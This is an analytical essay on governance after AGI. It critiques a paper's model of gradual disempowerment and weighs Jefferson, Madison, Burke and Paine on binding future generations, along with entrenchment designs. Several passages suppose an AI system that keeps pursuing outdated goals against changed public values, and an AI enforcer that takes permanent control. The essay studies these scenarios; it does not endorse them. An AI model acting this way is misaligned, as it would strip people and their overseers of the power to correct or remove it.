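Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose control over society through many small changes, without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that once AGI existed, the main cause of this process would be policy myopia, the tendency to put visible crises before hidden structural risks.

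The process would begin with AI systems that select information to attract attention, which would make dramatic events seem more urgent than slow ones. Governments would respond to these events because the public rewarded them for it. A health ministry, for example, might keep moving its epidemiologists from pandemic planning to whatever is in the news. The best of them would leave because they could never finish their work, and the ministry would start to rely on an AI for long-term planning. With less practice, the remaining staff would become worse at judging the AI's plans and have more reason to accept them. Elections and budgets would continue, but eventually nobody in the ministry could contest a recommendation. The AI might then keep pursuing the values people held when they set its goals, even if the public had since changed its mind.

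Sahoo expresses part of this as an equation:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αu*ₜ)

Here *C* is people's capacity to judge and change the AI's recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions they delegate, and *u* is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if not. Sahoo sets *δ*, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 8 percent and *α*, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 percent. This *δ* is unrelated to time preference. A government that delegated everything would therefore lose 17 percent of its capacity each year and have about 16 percent left after ten years. A second equation makes delegation rise as capacity falls, so the two changes reinforce each other.

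In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls past a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With other values for the two rates, this takes 8 to 50 years, but it always happens unless governments redesign their institutions. He takes this as a sign that the result is robust. However, the first equation never lets capacity grow, whatever the rates, so the simulations cannot show that real institutions would be unable to recover. The recovery Sahoo reports under his full set of reforms must therefore come from something the printed equation leaves out.

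The data behind the model are weak. Sahoo supports his figure for disuse with a monthly loss of 10 to 20 percent in complex cognitive skills, but the psychology article he cites for that loss is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He also tries to validate the argument with the US budget. By his count, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which he describes as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. These percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is about a twentieth of that. Even accurate budget data would not test the part of the loop that involves AGI, and ordinary electoral incentives could explain why spending on prevention fell.

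Sahoo acknowledges that the model ignores sudden political change, that one country's budget is limited evidence and that the rates are uncertain. His workshop paper is best read as a hypothesis. The first steps in its argument are plausible, since governments already neglect prevention and people lose skills they don't use. The claim that the loss becomes irreversible has no comparable support.

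### Protected budgets and slow decisions

Sahoo doubts that the usual safeguards, such as a formal right to challenge an AI's decision, would be enough, because they require experts who can recognise a bad decision, and the loop removes those experts. A register of complaints could make matters worse if AI systems reviewed the complaints and rejected nearly all of them while the public felt reassured.

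He would instead give prevention agencies constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. The American nuclear waste fund supports part of this idea, because it collected plenty of money but depended on Congress to release it each year. A protected budget would keep specialists employed between crises. But it would also protect an agency that prepared for the wrong danger, and a minority of legislators could block any attempt to redirect the money. Regular outside reviews would reduce this risk if the reviewers could change what an agency worked on without cutting its total funding.

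Sahoo also wants people to deliberate on the most important decisions even when an AI could make them faster. Deliberating would keep their skills in use and give opponents time to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI. Governments could do both by using AI quickly for analysis and reversible decisions, and reserving slow procedures for irreversible ones. Even then, delay would do more harm the faster technology advances.

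Officials could preserve their skill with less effort by practising on a sample of cases. A department that handled 10,000 cases a year could give a random 500 to officials working without AI, then compare their decisions with the AI's. Sahoo suggests watching whether people challenge AI recommendations less often, but this could happen either because officials had become passive or because the advice had improved. The comparison would help to distinguish these explanations, at least where someone could later establish which decision was better.

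His remaining proposals include permanent forums in which regions and generations debate their values, and barriers between economic, political and cultural power. The forums would be fairly easy to try. The barriers would involve capital controls and limits on companies' political speech. An untested model is a poor justification for such broad restrictions.

### Advice on behalf of the unborn

Even if all of this worked, an AI's honest advice might help people in the distant future but harm those now alive. Kissinger and colleagues think that people might accept the AI's longer view in principle, particularly if it could explain its reasons, but would strongly resist a policy that hurt them. Open revolt would be likely, and it might be impossible to govern people by reason alone. They think a political community also depends on history, charisma and shared feeling, so rulers who tried to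 govern this way could destroy the state they were trying to improve.

This is a prediction by experienced observers, who offer no experiment or survey to support it. Barnfield's experiment provides more mixed evidence, since participants accepted long delays when enough lives were at stake. Where people resist because they doubt the benefits will arrive, an AI with a good forecasting record might reassure them about the next few years, but it could not have a record of accurate forecasts centuries ahead. Participants in Barnfield's experiment also did not have to decide whether to accept a serious loss on an AI's advice.

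Even an AI with perfect foresight could not work out from its predictions alone how much living people should give up for later generations. Suppose a policy takes 10 units of wellbeing from living people and gives 100 units to people 300 years later. An AI adviser with no time preference would recommend it. One that discounted wellbeing by 1 percent a year would value the benefit at about 5 units and advise against the policy. The two advisers would agree on every fact and differ only in the discount rate that somebody had given them. People could reject the first adviser's recommendation without being short-sighted, because they might think that nobody has a duty to make so large a sacrifice.

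Voters would have reason to be suspicious of an AI's advice, since a ruler who controlled the AI could use it to justify almost any hardship. An elected government that wanted consent would have to publish the assumptions behind the advice, show how the advice would change under different values, and leave the decision with people who could refuse. Voters might then accept a small sacrifice and reject a large one, as they do with other policies.

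### What would decide the outcome

Whether AI makes a government more or less far-sighted depends largely on who can check the AI. A finance ministry that scores its AI's forecasts, uses models from several suppliers and keeps staff who can work without them can correct its mistakes. A ministry that bought the same system to save money and dismissed those staff could look just as competent for some years, because both ministries would be getting the same advice.

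Rivalry also matters, because a state can take time to deliberate only if it does not expect to lose everything in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after AGI, are feasible only if work on them begins before an intelligence explosion. For example, two powers might each value total victory at 100, an equal share at 80 and defeat at 0. While each has a 50 percent chance of winning, competing is worth 50 to each, so both should prefer to share. Once one side's chance reaches 90 percent, competing is worth 90 to it, so it has no selfish reason to sign a power-sharing treaty, even if AI has by then become very good at drafting and verifying one.

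## May one generation bind the generations after it?

A treaty or constitution that AI systems could enforce for centuries would govern people who had never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson asked in 1789 whether anyone may do that. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, which he wrote as American minister in Paris, he remarked that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed ever to have raised the question. He thought the answer was plainly no, because the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living". (Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy its fruits without owning it.)

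### Nineteen years

Jefferson used a French mortality table to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts. In a population that matched the table, half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. He concluded that no nation could validly take on a debt it would not repay within 19 years, and that every constitution and law expires after the same time. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, "is an act of force and not of right".

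People now live longer. If everyone lived to 82 and the population were stable, half of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead after about 30 years. The law would then need renewing about 33 times to last a millennium, compared with 52 times on Jefferson's figures.

The principle limits what the living may do as well as freeing their successors. Jefferson imagined Louis XV borrowing from Genoa so that his contemporaries could "eat, drink, and be merry". The loan would carry no interest for 19 years and then 12.5 percent a year forever, so later generations would owe interest on money that only the first had spent. By the same reasoning, a government that let a company release an AI system nobody could withdraw would be using up something that belonged to later people.

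Jefferson expected the objection that an expiry date is unnecessary because later people can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than it sounds. Legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. A bad law with no expiry date can therefore survive long after most people have turned against it.

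Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one, but he doubted that a country could put it into practice. He argued that a government refounded every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that there might be an interval with no government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so land would lose value as those laws neared expiry, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight people who wanted new ones. The obstacles Jefferson had listed would also make it hard to renew a good law.

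Madison also thought that the dead have claims on us, because the living enjoy what earlier people built. Money borrowed to repel an invader, for example, may spare many later generations from foreign rule. Instead of a time limit, he proposed that the burdens we pass on should not exceed the benefits that come with them. He thought people tacitly consent to an old law if they live under it without objecting. But he wanted legislators to keep Jefferson's principle in view as a "salutary curb" on the living.

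Madison's test would allow a government to impose a burdensome AI safeguard on its successors if the safeguard protected them from something worse. But the people who impose the burden also judge whether the protection outweighs it. Their successors can correct a mistake only if they can change the rule.

### Burke's partnership and Paine's reply

Edmund Burke, a British politician and critic of the French Revolution, described society in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims in science, art and virtue take many generations to achieve. He therefore thought it wrong to treat each generation as a separate owner. In his view, the living may not break up the partnership because they imagine they could design something better. The strength of this view is that each generation owes its freedom to inherited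 courts, habits and knowledge, which it could ruin in a decade and would need more than a century to rebuild.

Burke's partnership between generations supports inherited institutions, but gives no special authority to whoever is alive when AGI arrives. A group that permanently fixed its ideals in AI systems would be taking control from partners not yet born, based on an untested design. Burke's argument is a better case for slow change than for preventing change.

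Thomas Paine answered Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791). Burke had cited declarations made after the revolution of 1688, in which Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. He wrote that the Parliament of 1688 had no more right to control the people of his day than they had to control people living a hundred or a thousand years later. He argued that an old law draws its force from the consent of living people, who could repeal it and have not done so. People cannot give this kind of consent to a law they may not repeal.

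Paine could safely mock such clauses because Parliament had no means of enforcing them after its members died. He said it might as well have voted to live for ever. AGI could make such enforcement possible. In the constitution MacAskill describes, a stored mind would go on interpreting the founders' wishes long after their deaths, which is close to what Paine thought absurd.

Philosophers disagree about whether we rule over future people. Schmidt and Barrett cite Ludvig Beckman, who says we do not, because future people will be able to repeal or modify any law we pass. Tyler John disagrees, arguing that whatever obliges a state to justify itself to its living subjects, such as its power to coerce them, also connects it to later ones. Beckman's argument is convincing for ordinary laws but fails for a rule that nobody can repeal. The more firmly a government binds later people, the stronger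 their claim to a say in the decision, though they can never have one.

### Does protection require permanence?

If later parliaments can revise a safeguard for the distant future, one of them may drop it shortly before it is needed. But preventing them from revising it would take away part of later generations' power to govern themselves, even though those generations may understand the problem much better than we do.

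Gregory and Maheshwari argue in a forum post that no design avoids this dilemma. They say institutions built to serve the distant future need permanence, irreversible decisions, rule by experts, protection from voters, and priority for future people's interests when they conflict with ours, whereas democracy depends on regular elections, reversible policies, officials accountable to their contemporaries, and an open future. They compare the reform to replacing the parts of a car, which is still a car with a new engine but becomes something else if enough parts are changed.

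Gregory and Maheshwari's best argument is cumulative. Many democracies already have a supreme court and a central bank that voters cannot easily control. If a country handled AI, pandemics, climate and a large part of the budget in the same way, its elections could end up deciding very little. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that humanity's survival might justify this loss of democratic control. They object to the claim, which they attribute to Schmidt and Barrett, that there is no loss.

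But their argument shows only that permanence would be useful to someone who cared about nothing except the distant future. A commenter on the post points out that a policy still does some good if a simple majority can repeal it. Campaigners for animal welfare might also like laws that 90 percent of voters could not overturn, and nobody concludes from this that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. Freitas-Groff's study of referendums supports the commenter's point, since ordinary laws that had narrowly passed were still much more likely to be in force a century later than proposals that had narrowly failed. Some safeguards also need to work only once, so a test that stops a fatal AI system will have prevented the disaster even if a later parliament abolishes the test.

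A government can also care about the distant future without always putting future people's interests first. Gregory and Maheshwari conclude that those interests must always prevail by adding up the interests of perhaps quadrillions of future people, but a government need not decide by such totals. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish the view that the long-run future is *the* key moral priority from the weaker view that it is one among several. Only the stronger view comes close to requiring that future interests always prevail. A country could, for example, reserve 10 percent of its public resources for the long term and leave the rest to ordinary politics.

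Their claim that self-government conflicts with protection over millennia does hold for rules that become worthless if they lapse once. If a weapons ban has to stay in force continuously, even a 1 percent chance of repeal in each four-year parliament leaves it only an 8 percent chance of lasting a millennium.

Supporters of such rules can argue that the stakes justify them. Schmidt and Barrett cite John Halstead's argument that nearly every major theory of democracy lets good outcomes override democratic procedure when the stakes are high enough. They also cite Ross Mittiga, who argues that an emergency can legitimize measures that would be illegitimate in normal times. Most people accept something like this during a war or a pandemic, and human extinction would be worse than either. But wars and pandemics end, and voters can then judge what the government did. Schmidt and Barrett warn that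 a government in a perpetual state of emergency should alarm longtermists in particular, since it could use its powers to make itself permanent. They add that most theorists deny that doing enough good can make a state legitimate.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule or a hold on power harder to change than it would be under ordinary law or politics. It comes in degrees, and the table shows how much future generations would have to do to remove a rule.

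| Design | If later people do nothing | What they must do to end the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule expires | Nothing | US ban on assault weapons, 1994–2004 |
| Ordinary law with a review clause | The rule continues | Pass a repeal by simple majority | California's SB 53 |
| Treaty with a trial term | Depends on what the treaty provides for the end of the term | Decline to extend it, or withdraw | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970–1995 |
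| Constitutional rule | The rule continues | Win a supermajority | Most of the US Constitution |
| Unamendable clause | The rule continues | Replace the constitution | Germany, since 1949 |
| Constitution that AGI enforces | The rule continues | Possibly nothing would work | None yet |

**Sunset clauses** apply Jefferson's idea to single laws. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of those permanent. If a legislature is deadlocked, a law with an expiry date lapses, which helps whoever opposes it. Expiry dates are therefore a good check on powers that a government might abuse, but a weak protection against an industry that wants to be free of a rule.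 An AI law could put expiry dates on emergency powers and on technical thresholds that soon go out of date, while its basic prohibitions stayed in force until the legislature repealed them.

Sunset clauses alone cannot protect anyone for a thousand years. If a rule needed 52 renewals in that time, and each had a 95 percent chance of success, the rule would have a 7 percent chance of surviving them all.

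**The Non-Proliferation Treaty** took effect in 1970 and obliged most of its members not to acquire nuclear weapons, at first for a trial period of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted no time limit, but some countries, including Italy, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. The treaty therefore required a conference at the end of the trial period to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote.

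This procedure let people with a generation's experience of the rule decide whether to keep it. But countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to make a further extension depend on disarmament, in return for political promises and a stronger review process. A member can still leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty could also begin with a trial period, but it would have to be much shorter than 25 years, and the trial would be useless if something irreversible happened during it.

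**Germany's constitution** of 1949 forbids any amendment that touches human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. According to *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, a review of legal scholar Yaniv Roznai's book, most experts at the time doubted that this clause could stop another descent into barbarism, but hoped it would at least keep a future dictatorship from looking legitimate. Judges and officials would then have a clear legal reason to disobey a dictator.

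The German constitution also provides for its own replacement by one that the German people freely adopt, although lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the principles the clause protects. The clause mainly protects the ability of later Germans to choose their own policies, which makes it easier to defend than a clause that fixed the policies themselves. The case for protecting federalism is more doubtful, since many democracies are not federal.

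Unamendable clauses have become more common. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, 17 percent of new constitutions contained them between 1789 and 1944, and 27 percent did between 1945 and 1988. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* advises drafters not to adopt them lightly, because a parliament may be unable to change the protected text even when it has reached consensus and has strong public support.

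### Protecting the procedure

Forethought's paper on lock-in suggests a way to combine lasting protection with self-government. An institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI systems might refuse to help with a coup, protect vote counts and carry out whatever voters decided. Such an institution would permanently protect the power to change any policy.

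Paine's own principle partly supports this. If every generation must be as free to act for itself as the one before, then a generation that abolished elections for good would take away the next one's freedom. A rule against doing so would bind people only by forbidding them to bind their successors. It would also answer much of Gregory and Maheshwari's objection, since voters could still dismiss officials and reverse their decisions.

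The procedure is hard to define because someone must decide who can vote. In 1789 most American states limited the vote largely to white men with property. If an AI had faithfully enforced those rules ever since, women might still be unable to vote. If voters could instead redefine the electorate, a majority could exclude everyone but its own supporters. The founders might allow the electorate only to expand, but that would also be unsafe if digital minds could vote, because a party with enough computers could create a million new supporters overnight. The founders would be choosing the rule for everyone, and their choice might matter more than any policy the voters later adopted.

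Moral reflection is harder still to define. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes his version of the "long reflection", the period of debate about values that MacAskill also favoured. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level, keep it there, and then work out what kind of future would be best. Ord hopes that people would agree on an answer, or at least find a compromise between the remaining views. He thinks they could act before the process was complete, as long as they were confident enough about the direction before each irreversible step.

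The long reflection is appealing because it leaves the largest decisions to people who will know more than we do. But those people would also have to wait. If it lasted 500 years, about 26 of Jefferson's generations would have to put off some of what they most wanted to do, such as settling other star systems, and many who disagreed would die before the question was settled. Somebody would have to stop those who refused to wait, which is why Hanson fears that the enforcer itself could freeze values. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over. Impatient voters could end it at any election if a majority had that power, while a council of the wise would have a reason to keep it going indefinitely.

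### If we don't, will somebody else?

A government might refuse on principle to entrench anything. The best objection is that this would leave the decision to less scrupulous groups, which may bind later generations far more tightly. Karnofsky's asymmetry implies that such a group would need to win only once to do so.

Every regime that wants to entrench itself can use the same argument, that its opponents would do worse. Suteu, a legal scholar who studies unamendable clauses in countries emerging from conflict or dictatorship, observes that drafters have used such clauses to protect human rights, secularism, presidential term limits, and both republics and monarchies. Republicans and monarchists can both make the argument sincerely.

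In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to keep the country from breaking up. The Civil War began the following month, so they were right that a catastrophe was near, but the amendment would have protected an atrocity to avert it. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country adopted an amendment that abolished slavery.

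One test of such a claim is whether its supporters would still accept the rule if their rivals wrote the details and enforced it. A ban on anyone using AI to seize permanent power might pass, because it protects people who disagree about almost everything else. A rule that preserved one party's ideology would fail, and the 1861 amendment would have failed even more clearly if anyone had asked enslaved people.

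Even a good rule needs an enforcer, and the enforcer could itself take permanent control. Suppose that without an enforcer there is a 20 percent chance that somebody takes permanent control this century. An enforcer strong enough to stop other groups reduces this to 5 percent, but has a 10 percent chance of taking control itself. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 15 percent, a modest improvement. If the enforcer's own risk is 20 percent, the total rises to 24 percent, and the country would be safer without it. Nobody can estimate these figures for an institution that has never existed, which greatly weakens the claim that somebody must act first.

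Later people could still revise some other defences. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that a strong commitment to freedom may itself reduce the risk of totalitarian rule, and that free societies are less likely to lock in particular values. Independent courts, rival parties and soldiers who may refuse an order all make it harder for one group to take all power. None of these defences requires a permanent guard, but all would weaken if a government replaced people who can say no with obedient machines.
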